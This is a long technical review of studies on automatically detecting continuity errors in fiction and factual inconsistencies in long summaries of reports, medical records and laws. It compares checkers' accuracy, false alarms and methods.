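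In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) tested a baseline in which a small entailment model compared every pair of sentences in short stories, half of which contained a planted contradiction. The model flagged all of the flawed stories but also more than 90% of the sound ones, and it picked out the right passages in only 2% of the flawed stories. Many pairs of sentences look contradictory only when read without the rest of the story. For example, "the door was locked" seems to conflict with "she walked in" if the sentence where somebody finds a key is left out.

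An LLM that reads the whole story doesn't have to compare every pair of statements, but it has to notice which details will matter later. Some contradictions also depend on facts that no sentence states. Ahuja and colleagues therefore count a statement as a continuity error if the rest of the story and what readers take for granted about the world imply that it is false. One of their examples is a familiar complaint about *Citizen Kane*, that reporters spend the film investigating Kane's last word although he seems to die with nobody there to hear it.

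### A wound that heals and a wound that moves

States are harder to check than fixed facts because they are allowed to change. Suppose that in chapter 4 of the novel about the mill, Tomas burns his right hand so badly that he can't hold a pen. Each of these later passages differs from chapter 4 in some way:

| Later passage | Contradiction? | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The morning after the fire, Tomas writes a letter with his right hand. | Yes | A bad burn doesn't heal overnight. |
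| The following spring, he writes a letter with his right hand. | No | Months have passed, so the hand can have healed without the book saying so. |
| The following spring, the scar is on his left hand. | Yes | A scar doesn't change hands, however long the wait. |
| In chapter 15, Tomas remembers a summer before the fire, when his right hand was unmarked. | No | The chapter comes later in the book but describes an earlier time. |

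A checker has to track which hand Tomas burned, when he burned it and how much time has passed in the story, rather than how many pages. It also has to know what kinds of change are possible, because flagging every unexplained change would wrongly flag the healed hand, and accepting every change would miss the scar. Arthur Conan Doyle made a mistake like the scar when he gave Dr Watson a war wound in the arm in one Sherlock Holmes novel and in the leg in the next.

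Language models make similar mistakes. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) tested models as narrators of interactive stories based on films. In one story, based on *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, a raft is fully inflated after the rapids and deflated in the next village. The two descriptions are compatible, since a raft can lose its air, but the error is that the story includes no event that deflates it.

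### Planting plot holes in old stories

Ahuja and colleagues built their test from human-written stories, mostly fairy tales, myths and legends, and used GPT-4 models to plant the errors.

1. A model divides a story into three acts.
2. It lists what the first act establishes about the characters and setting, and rates how much each fact matters to the rest of the plot. The researchers kept only facts of middling importance.
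3. It rewrites the whole story as if one of those facts were false.
4. A program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. A model looks at the changed lines and says whether they create a contradiction. The story stays in only if it says yes in at least four of five attempts.
6. At least three people read the story and the proposed error, and a majority must agree that the error is real.

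About 70% of the stories that reached the last step passed it. In one, a traveller eats at a house, and the girls there then go out and he "did not see them again". In the altered version, they are still there when two men carry in a corpse. Another story introduces Sir Launcelot as courteous and glad of other knights' fame, but in the new ending his aloofness and pursuit of personal glory cause tension at court.

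The main test has 207 flawed stories and 207 unaltered ones, averaging 731 words. A longer version has 97 flawed and 103 unaltered fairy tales, averaging 2,703 words. In the detection task, a model classifies each story as containing a continuity error or not. In the localisation task, it must also quote the sentences that contain the error and the sentences they contradict, and it gets credit if it includes at least one correct sentence of each kind.

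One Norwegian tale shows why localisation matters. Trolls come to Halvor's cottage every Christmas Eve to eat, so his family sets out a feast and leaves. In the altered version, the trolls look around puzzled because they can't find their usual feast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged the story as containing an error, but for the wrong reason. It objected that Halvor later tells the trolls a fierce white bear is lying under his stove, although the bear belonged to a passing traveller. But Halvor is bluffing to keep the trolls away. A second Claude call, which was supposed to reject bad objections, accepted this one. The answer is scored as correct for detection but wrong for localisation.

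### Results on short and longer stories

The table shows the share of planted errors each reader flagged, the share it also located correctly, and the share of sound stories it flagged. The shares of sound stories flagged and the students' localisation score are approximations calculated from the published figures.

| Reader | Short: flagged | Short: located | Short: false alarms | Longer: flagged | Longer: located | Longer: false alarms |
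|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English students | 64% | 48% | 12% | – | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 64% | 31% | 77% | 33% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with second check | 63% | 51% | 15% | 49% | 30% | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 87% | 72% | 41% | 81% | 46% | 70% |
| o1, medium effort | 42% | 32% | 2% | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 45% | 33% | 18% | 48% | 21% | 37% |

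On the short stories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the students were each right 76% of the time. The students rarely raised false alarms, and their mistakes came mostly from overlooking details. The model caught more errors but misread the stories more often. For example, it flagged a dog's return after death to testify in court as an error, even though the dog had talked from the beginning of the story. The human figure comes from nine undergraduates, with three answers per story on 50 stories, so its margin of error is at least seven points.

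On the longer stories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell to 56%, and when it reported an error in a flawed story, it pointed to the wrong passages more than half the time. A 2,700-word story is only about ten pages long. Length may not be the only cause, since the longer set contains only fairy tales and the lead author alone validated about two thirds of the annotated stories. But within the short set, 13 of 14 models also scored significantly worse as stories got longer, although the correlations were weak (−0.1 to −0.2).

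More reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. OpenAI's o1 was right on 71%, 70% and 69% of the short stories at low, medium and high effort. Its smaller model o3-mini improved from 55% to 63% on those stories, but at high effort it flagged about 93% of the longer sound stories. Ahuja and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often picked out something that was not an error and kept arguing that it was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception. Extended thinking raised its accuracy on short stories from 66% to 73%, mainly because the model flagged fewer sound stories.

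Some apparent false alarms were real errors. When people reviewed errors that models had reported in the unaltered stories, they accepted 8 of 37 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4 of 17 from o3-mini. The researchers left the stories with accepted errors out of the final scores, but the remaining stories may contain plot holes that no model reported.

### Faithful sentences that contradict each other

The same study found a kind of error that claim-by-claim checking can't catch, where each statement is faithful to the story but the statements make no sense together. In one fairy tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. A summary by Claude 3.5 Haiku leaves out the waking, so the dragon is asleep and then chasing the prince.

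Ahuja and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the second check to look for such problems in 200 fairy tales and models' summaries of them. It flagged 31% of the original tales. Among the summaries, GPT-4o's had the lowest rate, at 45%. The detector also flags about 31% of sound stories in the longer test, so the 45% is a poor estimate of how many summaries contradict themselves. The increase over the original tales is better evidence that summarising adds contradictions, although the detector may respond differently to summaries.

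### ConStory-Bench and its checker

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions that models make on their own. Their benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Of these, 751 give only a minimal plot, 432 ask the model to continue an opening, 422 ask it to expand an outline, and 395 supply a beginning and an end.

The checker is o4-mini with a separate prompt for each of five categories of error, which are divided into 19 subtypes. For each category, it collects potentially conflicting passages, compares them in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For each contradiction, it reports both quotations, their positions in the story and a reason. Collecting passages first reduces the number of pairs to compare, but details missed at that step are never compared. With the quotations, a person can check a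 reported contradiction in about a minute without rereading the story.

To validate the checker, Li and colleagues had a Qwen model plant 1,000 errors, 200 in each category, in 200 stories. Two professional web novelists looked for the same errors.

| Category | Examples | Errors the checker found | Checker's alarms that were correct | Errors the writers found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | Forgotten friends or abilities | 60.5% | 96.0% | 24.2% |
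| Factual detail | Eye colour, names, numbers | 62.5% | 84.5% | 6.8% |
| Timeline and plot | Dates, durations, effects without causes | 60.0% | 81.6% | 20.3% |
| World-building | Broken rules of magic, cities that move | 57.0% | 91.2% | 9.0% |
| Narrative style | Switching from "I" to "she" | 35.0% | 92.1% | 9.0% |
| All | | 55.0% | 88.4% | 13.9% |

The paper's text gives the writers' overall rate as 17.1% rather than 13.9%, but the checker did far better by either figure. Li and colleagues conclude that automatic checking is more comprehensive and reliable than human judgement, which is more than their evidence supports. The writers earned $1 per story and finished all 200 within two days. At eight hours a day, that is less than five minutes per story, and a story of the length the prompts ask for takes about half an hour to read. The comparison shows that hurried readers miss most contradictions,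 and people miss errors even in very short texts, but it didn't test careful editors. As in other tests with planted errors, the scores may not carry over to natural mistakes.

### When a reported contradiction isn't one

Li and colleagues published five of the contradictions the checker reported, one from each category. Some are convincing. A box of books is labelled "Donations – 1983", but a character remembers the donation from her schooldays in the late 1970s. Dorian's eyes are blue in one paragraph and emerald in another.

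Two of the others are doubtful, at least from the quotations. In one, the narrator lives under the ruins of a forgotten opera house, and a later passage begins "It happened on a night when the opera house was alive with anticipation." This reads like a memory from before the building fell into ruin, so it may not be an error, like Tomas's unmarked hand in the summer before the fire. In the other, a hitchhiker has been on the road since the age of 21, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and later says "About six years". The checker flagged a conflict between ten years of hitchhiking and six. But the decade is the time from when he started hitchhiking to the year 2000, so the two statements agree if the conversation takes place in about 1996.

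In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), human readers also found many false alarms when they reviewed 36 other stories that an automatic judge had assessed for ConStory-Bench errors. They confirmed four of the judge's eight alarms and found one error that it had missed. The numbers are small, but a drop in precision from 88% to 50% is to be expected when a checker moves from stories with five planted errors each to stories that seldom contain any.

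False alarms therefore also affect the rankings of models as writers. The main measure is errors per 10,000 words. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, at 0.113, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.520. That is about one reported error for every 11 stories by GPT-5 and one for every three by Claude. A handful of false alarms per hundred stories would make up much of GPT-5's total.

### Where the reported errors gather

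Most of the errors were in factual details and timelines. Stories written from a minimal plot usually had more errors than those written from an opening or an outline, perhaps because the model had to invent more of the facts. In two Qwen models, erroneous passages also had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the story as a whole, meaning that the model spread its probability more evenly over the possible next words. Entropy could direct a checker to risky passages, but calculating it requires access to the writing model's probabilities.

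Li and colleagues also measured where in a story the conflicting passages appear, for seven subtypes of error. Passages with contradictory dates are separated by 30% of the story's length on average, and passages with geographical contradictions by 31%. For confusions of perspective the average is only 5%, so a checker could find most of them by reading a page or two at a time. In the six subtypes other than confusions of perspective, the contradicting passage comes 34% to 49% of the way through on average, and they conclude that errors tend to appear around the middle.

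That is earlier than chance would predict, since the later of two randomly placed passages would on average fall two thirds of the way through a story. Either the models contradict themselves unusually early, or the checker overlooks contradictions near the end. The validation figures don't separate detection rates by position, so they can't show which explanation is right.

Results on longer stories suggest that missed errors are at least part of the problem. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, a judge read complete stories by the same writing system and reported an average of 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. Reported contradictions increased only two and a half times while story length increased five times, even though longer stories give a writer more to contradict.

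The study's remedy was to give the judge the whole story but have it report a contradiction only if the later passage falls in roughly the last 10,000 words, wherever the earlier passage is. In a test with planted explicit contradictions, the judge found them no less often when 100,000 words came before. An editor could check a whole novel by moving this 10,000-word window forward, but the judge would have to reread the earlier chapters for each window.

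### Keeping a running record

Several systems from 2026 try to prevent contradictions by recording the state of the story as they write. Their results measure how many errors a judge finds in the finished stories, so they don't show how well such a record would help a checker find errors in a novel someone else wrote.

NSTAgent, the system in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation*, keeps three lists: each character's current condition, past events that may matter later, and plot threads that are still unresolved. After each chapter, the model replaces the entry for any character who has changed, so "burned hand" can become "healed, with a scar". It can also search and reread earlier chapters. The comparison system rewrites a plain summary after every chapter.

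| Writing model | Story length | Errors per 10,000 words, with plain summary | With NSTAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10,000 words | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100,000 words | 11.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10,000 words | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100,000 words | 9.4 | 7.2 |

The record made no significant difference to errors in GPT-5.6 Luna's short stories but reduced them by 23% in its longest ones. Rereading helped at least as much as the record. In DeepSeek's 20,000-word stories, the error rate rose from 8.4 to 9.4 without the record and to 9.8 without access to earlier chapters. A checker would probably also need both the record and the earlier text, because a record can't contain every detail that later turns out to matter. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, people confirmed one error across 12 stories written with a structured memory and one across 12 written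 with the full text in view, so the memory had no measurable advantage.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, check each scene before it enters the record. Their program lists what must be true before the scene, what must have changed by the end and what must not happen. It then has the model repair sentences that break these conditions. They report 51% to 87% lower error density, except where the model alone had no reported errors.

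The percentages are based on only 20 stories per condition, and some are misleading. The reported reduction for Qwen3.5-Plus at the shortest length is 79%, but the published averages imply that the judge found one error in each set of 20 stories, with and without ConWriter. The error density fell because the error with ConWriter was in a story of about 14,000 words, while the error without it was in a story of about 3,000. The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 12,000 words is more convincing because the stories were of similar length in both conditions and the number of reported errors fell from about 16 to 8.

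The choice of judge can matter more than either system. In the ConWriter study, where o4-mini was the judge, stories that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote from minimal plots without any record had 1.3 errors per 10,000 words. In the NSTAgent study, where the judge was DeepSeek-V4-Pro with modified instructions, the same model's stories had 6.2, counted the same way, and were slightly shorter. The prompts differed and the ConWriter figure comes from only five stories, but the gap is nearly fivefold, so error densities from different studies can't be compared.

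## Reports, papers and other long documents outside fiction

Summaries of government reports should be easier to check than summaries of novels, because a report usually states its findings outright, with dates and figures, while a novel can show that two people have reconciled without saying so. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, compared 11 checkers on four collections of human-labelled summaries. Only about one in six of those summaries is of a story.

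| Collection | Sources | Summaries | Average source length | Summarisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiverSumm | Government reports, scientific papers | 293 | 2,000 and 4,400 words | BART, PEGASUS |
| LongEval | Short stories, medical papers | 80 | 7,500 and 3,900 words | BART, LongT5 and similar |
| Ramprasad '24 | US bills, medical papers | 200 | 1,700 and 1,800 words | Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 |
| UniSumEval | Reports, medical papers, stories, interviews, council meetings | 980 | 1,000 to 6,300 words | Nine models, from BART to GPT-4 |

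These sources are longer than news articles but shorter than novels. Even the longest group averages less than a tenth the length of a typical book in FABLES, so better scores here could come from shorter texts as well as from plainer writing.

### The best match among the chunks

Several of the checkers are small entailment models that read only a page or so at a time, so a program cuts the source into chunks. AlignScore, which has 355 million parameters, uses chunks of about 350 tokens, and the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck uses 500 words. The model scores the claim against each chunk, and the best score counts:

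score(claim) = max over all chunks of score(chunk, claim).

*MiniCheck* states that this rule assumes a single document is enough to support any supported claim. That assumption can easily fail for a long report. Suppose a summary says a council closed a bridge within three weeks of a failed inspection. Page 12 of the report dates the failed inspection to 3 March, and page 60 says the council closed the bridge on 20 March. The model might score the claim at 0.35 against page 12, which doesn't mention a closure, and at 0.40 against page 60, which doesn't mention the inspection. Both scores are below 0.5, so the program flags a faithful claim. Given both pages together, the model might score it at 0.95. *MiniCheck* suggests joining documents when a claim needs more than one, but a program would first have to find the right two pages.

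MiniCheck's training teaches the model to combine evidence, but only within short passages. In one method, GPT-4 takes each fact in a claim and writes two sentences that establish it only when read together. It then writes a passage containing all the sentences, and other versions that each leave one out. Those versions usually no longer support the claim. A second method starts from human-written documents and deletes their sentences one at a time. The passages average 189 words in the first method and 164 in the second.

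Taking the best match also lets more unfaithful claims pass, because each extra chunk is another chance for a mistake. If a model wrongly finds support in 1% of chunks, and its errors are independent, it will pass an unfaithful claim about 12% of the time in a 6,300-word report of 13 chunks and about 87% of the time in a 100,000-word novel of 200 chunks.

Two of the 11 checkers use Zhong and Litman's own method from *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, which divides the source according to its structure and gives the sentences of a summary different weights. With MiniCheck as the underlying model, the method raised balanced accuracy on LongEval from 77.9% to 83.8%, but on the other three collections it changed accuracy by only about a point, up or down.

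### Agreement with human labels

The table shows balanced accuracy on single sentences for seven of the checkers. FineSurE is a method of prompting a language model to give a reason and an error type along with its verdict.

| Checker | DiverSumm | Ramprasad '24 | LongEval | UniSumEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 68.7% | 66.1% | 72.2% | 61.9% |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 68.4% | 58.8% | 77.9% | 61.2% |
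| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 70.3% | 60.1% | 87.9% | 71.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, structured chunks | 75.9% | 66.1% | 86.2% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70.5% | 60.3% | 88.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 61.5% | 88.7% | 75.9% |
| FineSurE | 76.7% | 64.9% | 84.6% | 77.2% |

False alarms were as much of a problem as they are with novels. In UniSumEval, 392 of 5,299 sentences are unfaithful. FineSurE caught about 285 of them but flagged 1,129 sentences in all, so only a quarter of its flags were correct. AlignScore caught about 154, and 17% of its flags were correct. On DiverSumm, FineSurE caught 90% of the unfaithful sentences, but 22% of its flags were correct.

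Some of these alarms were justified. Zhong and Litman looked at the 200 sentences in DiverSumm that the checkers most often got wrong. Annotators had passed 177 of them, but many of those were incomplete or ungrammatical and should have been marked.

UniSumEval can be used to compare different kinds of source. The figures below are correlations between a checker's score for a summary and the share of the summary's sentences that people judged faithful.

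| Checker | Reports | Medical papers | Council meetings | Interviews | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| AlignScore | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.20 | −0.09 |

Plainly stated facts seem to help somewhat. The seven-billion-parameter model did much better on papers and reports than on stories, but the advantage was smaller and less consistent for GPT-4o and Gemini. Interviews were about as hard as stories, perhaps because their facts emerge from an exchange between speakers. The smaller MiniCheck, which also did badly on the summaries in StorySumm, was of little use on any of the five. With about 200 summaries in each group, the margin of error is at least 0.1,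 so small differences in the table mean little.

### One score for a whole summary

Tests on short summaries usually give each summary a yes-or-no label based on the strict rule. Zhong and Litman argue that long summaries need a continuous score, equal to the share of their sentences that are faithful. Otherwise, a summary with one unfaithful sentence out of 15 gets the same label as a summary in which all 15 are unfaithful.

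Their yes-or-no results also suffer from the choice of cut-off. They averaged each checker's sentence scores and used 0.5 as the threshold for calling a summary faithful. A perfect checker would give a summary with one bad sentence in 15 an average of 0.93 and wrongly pass it, since one bad sentence makes a summary unfaithful under the strict label. On DiverSumm, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of only 53% for whole summaries. Yet it had an 82% chance of scoring a randomly chosen faithful summary higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one (a measure called AUC, which needs no cut-off). AlignScore had the best balanced accuracy, 74%, probably because it flagged 44% of all sentences and so pulled more averages below 0.5.

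On DiverSumm and UniSumEval, the two largest collections, ranking the checkers by AUC gave nearly the same order as ranking them by correlation with the continuous labels. Most of the problem there came from the cut-off, not the yes-or-no labels. For LongEval, however, the published scores imply that only five of the 80 summaries are free of errors. Half of each checker's balanced accuracy depends on those five, so the continuous score is clearly better.

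With a continuous score, as with a yes-or-no label, a checker can get credit for flagging the wrong sentence. Zhong and Litman themselves recommend that future tests measure whether checkers find the specific errors.

### Summaries by newer models

Correlations with human labels fell sharply as the summarisers improved. These figures are again from UniSumEval.

| Checker | BART and T5 | Open LLMs | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 |
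|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| AlignScore | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

The fall is partly arithmetical, because when nearly all summaries are almost free of errors, a checker has little variation left to predict. But the checkers also caught a smaller share of the errors that remained. Gemini, GPT-4o and the Bespoke model together caught about 64% of the statements that BART and T5 had added from outside the source, but only 7% of those that the newest group had added. The 7% figure is probably based on about 20 sentences. The same three checkers also flagged 3% of the newest group's faithful sentences, compared with 9% for BART and T5, so they were more lenient overall with the newest group.

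The small detectors showed the opposite trend, flagging 32% of the newest group's faithful sentences, up from 11%. Older summarisers tend to copy the source's wording, which may make it easier for a small model to match their sentences to the source.

Some of the missed errors are debatable. Annotators rejected a sentence by GPT-4 about a story's themes because the story doesn't state them. Others are clear mistakes that sound plausible, such as a summary of a veterinary paper that calls MAP a chronic disease of ruminants, when MAP is the organism that causes the disease. Only GPT-4o and Gemini flagged this error. Even if a paper states such a fact explicitly, a checker still has to distinguish between two closely related things.

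### Reading the whole document in one pass

*Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids splitting documents into chunks by giving a small model up to 32,000 tokens at once. The model is an encoder, which reads text in both directions and labels words instead of generating them. It marks each word of an answer as supported or unsupported, so a reader can see which part to check.

1. The researchers start from an encoder built for shorter texts and rescale the way it represents the positions of words.
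2. They train it to fill in hidden words in the second half of a long text, choosing words that also appear in the first half. Ordinary fill-in training mostly rewards looking at nearby words, and the encoder forgets how to look further back.
3. They then train it on answers with labelled unsupported words.

In the third step, giving extra weight to the rare unsupported words produced too many false alarms. Training on collections in which 89% to 100% of the answers were unfaithful also did, because the model learned to predict errors too often.

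The long test has 337 answers about documents of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, and a language model planted errors in half of the answers. Of the 800 documents collected for the benchmark, 489 are stories and only 88 are government reports, so this is largely another test on fiction. The encoder, which read the whole document, had a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.50, which implies a precision of about 0.46. A model limited to 8,000 tokens lost some of the text in 95% of cases and had a recall of 0.06. Liu and colleagues say that the gap between the two models widened as documents got longer.

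They attribute the low recall to evidence missing from the shorter model's input. This explanation is incomplete, because a checker given less of the source should find support for fewer words and flag more of them. The shorter model may have learned to flag only contradictions present in its input, or truncation may have removed part of the answer, which comes last in the input. The comparison shows only that discarding text is harmful. A comparison with a MiniCheck-style detector, which would check every page, would be more informative.

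A model that can take in a long text can't necessarily connect its parts. When the researchers tested how far back the encoder could find a word, it was reliable up to about 2,000 tokens and did poorly at 4,000 or more. The two pages about the bridge would be much further apart than that. On a standard test with short texts, the encoder's F1 for individual words was 0.53, compared with 0.62 for an existing detector, though its score for whole answers was only two points below the detector's.

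Its main advantage is speed. In batches of eight, a check took 2 milliseconds at 512 tokens, 11 at 8,000, 32 at 16,000 and 63 at 24,000. Stopping after 16 of the model's 22 layers cut the time at 24,000 tokens to 47 milliseconds and kept 97% of the F1 for whole answers on a validation set.

### FaithLens

In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to explain its verdicts. They started with about 35,600 public examples, for which DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict. They kept about 11,900, discarding examples if the verdict was wrong, the explanation did not make the untrained Llama more confident of the right label, or the example did not help with a varied set of other cases.

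After training on these, the model was trained on another 16,700 claims. It received one reward for a correct verdict and another if its explanation led an untrained Llama to the correct verdict. The second reward favours explanations that contain usable evidence, and the explanations scored lower without that reward.

FaithLens had an average F1 of 86.4 across 12 tasks, while GPT-5.2 had 86.1, o3 had 82.1 and the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck had 80.7. Checking 1,200 claims cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. At about that sample size, the margin of error is roughly two points, so FaithLens and GPT-5.2 are effectively tied. Without the filtering, FaithLens's score fell to 81.2.

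The tests give little evidence of how FaithLens performs on long documents. The news articles among them typically have fewer than 500 words, and the task that demands the most reasoning draws on at most four Wikipedia articles. Much of the training material was made with MiniCheck's methods, which use passages of under 200 words. The fine-tuned model in LongNovel shows that a model of this size can learn to judge summaries of much longer texts, but FaithLens would need to be tested on such texts itself.

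### A patient's stay in hospital

A hospital record is a long document in which the same fact may appear in many notes, and later notes may make earlier ones out of date. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) checked accounts of 100 hospital stays against the patients' clinical notes. For each patient, they used one account written by a doctor and one generated by Llama 3.1 70B. They split the accounts into 13,290 statements, some whole sentences and some single claims.

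Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement as supported, not supported (contradicted or only partly supported) or not addressed. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label. The final label was the one most of the three chose, and other physicians decided the 478 statements that had no majority.

The automatic checker splits the record into facts as well. For each statement, it retrieves up to 50 of these facts, with the date and type of each source note, and Llama 3.1 70B gives the verdict. In one example, an account correctly states that a patient had worsening septic shock and was intubated, but wrongly gives the shock as the reason for the intubation. According to the notes, doctors intubated the patient for a procedure, and the checker rejected the claim.

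On the Llama-written accounts, the checker matched the human consensus labels for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single claims. The clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims. Chung and colleagues suggest that the checker exceeds the average clinician, but they compared the checker with the consensus and the clinicians with each other. Two people who each match the consensus 94% of the time, with independent errors on a yes-or-no question, will agree with each other only about 89% of the time. By this estimate, the average clinician matches the consensus more often than the checker does on single claims and about as often on sentences.

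Agreement was much lower, between 31% and 34%, on the statements that matter most, those that at least one clinician had marked "not supported". If two clinicians agree and the third dissents, one of the three pairs agrees, which is 33%. The three therefore rarely all rejected the same statement, and a high overall score mostly reflects agreement about supported statements.

On the doctors' own accounts, the checker matched the human labels for about 79% of statements, even with the two negative labels merged. The doctors had known things that were missing from the available notes. Retrieving more facts helped more than changing any other setting, and accuracy was still rising at 50 facts, much as GPT-4o's was with 50 excerpts in NoCha. More retrieval can't correct errors in the record, though. Clinicians copy old notes into new ones, and the checker treats a copied mistake as a fact about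 the patient.

Results elsewhere in medicine vary with the judge's task. *Artificial Authority*, a review, describes a study by Croxford and colleagues in which a judge rated patient-record summaries on nine qualities, including organisation. Its ratings agreed closely with clinicians' ratings, with a coefficient of 0.82, and it took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for the clinicians. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* compared six models with radiologists specifically on unfaithful content. Consistency was between 0.37 and 0.55, and the models both missed errors and reported errors that did not exist.

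### Experts and the details of a law

The low scores on the Ramprasad collection may be due as much to its labels as to the checkers. The two attorneys who labelled summaries of US bills had a kappa of 0.17, and the two doctors who labelled summaries of medical papers had a kappa of 0.11. If each attorney had flagged ten sentences in every 100, a kappa of 0.17 would mean that they agreed on 85 of the 100 but had only two or three flagged sentences in common, so no checker could score well against both of them.

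Experts agree more when the question is narrower. In *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) asked three specialists to pick out particular details from regulations, and their kappa was 0.76. The study sorts the errors models make when they analyse regulations into a wrong limit, a wrong unit, a wrong scope, a change of force (such as "should" for "shall") and a missing condition. It does not cover how well a judge catches these errors. A checker for legal summaries could ask about each type separately, and specialists would probably agree on the right answers more often than the two attorneys did.
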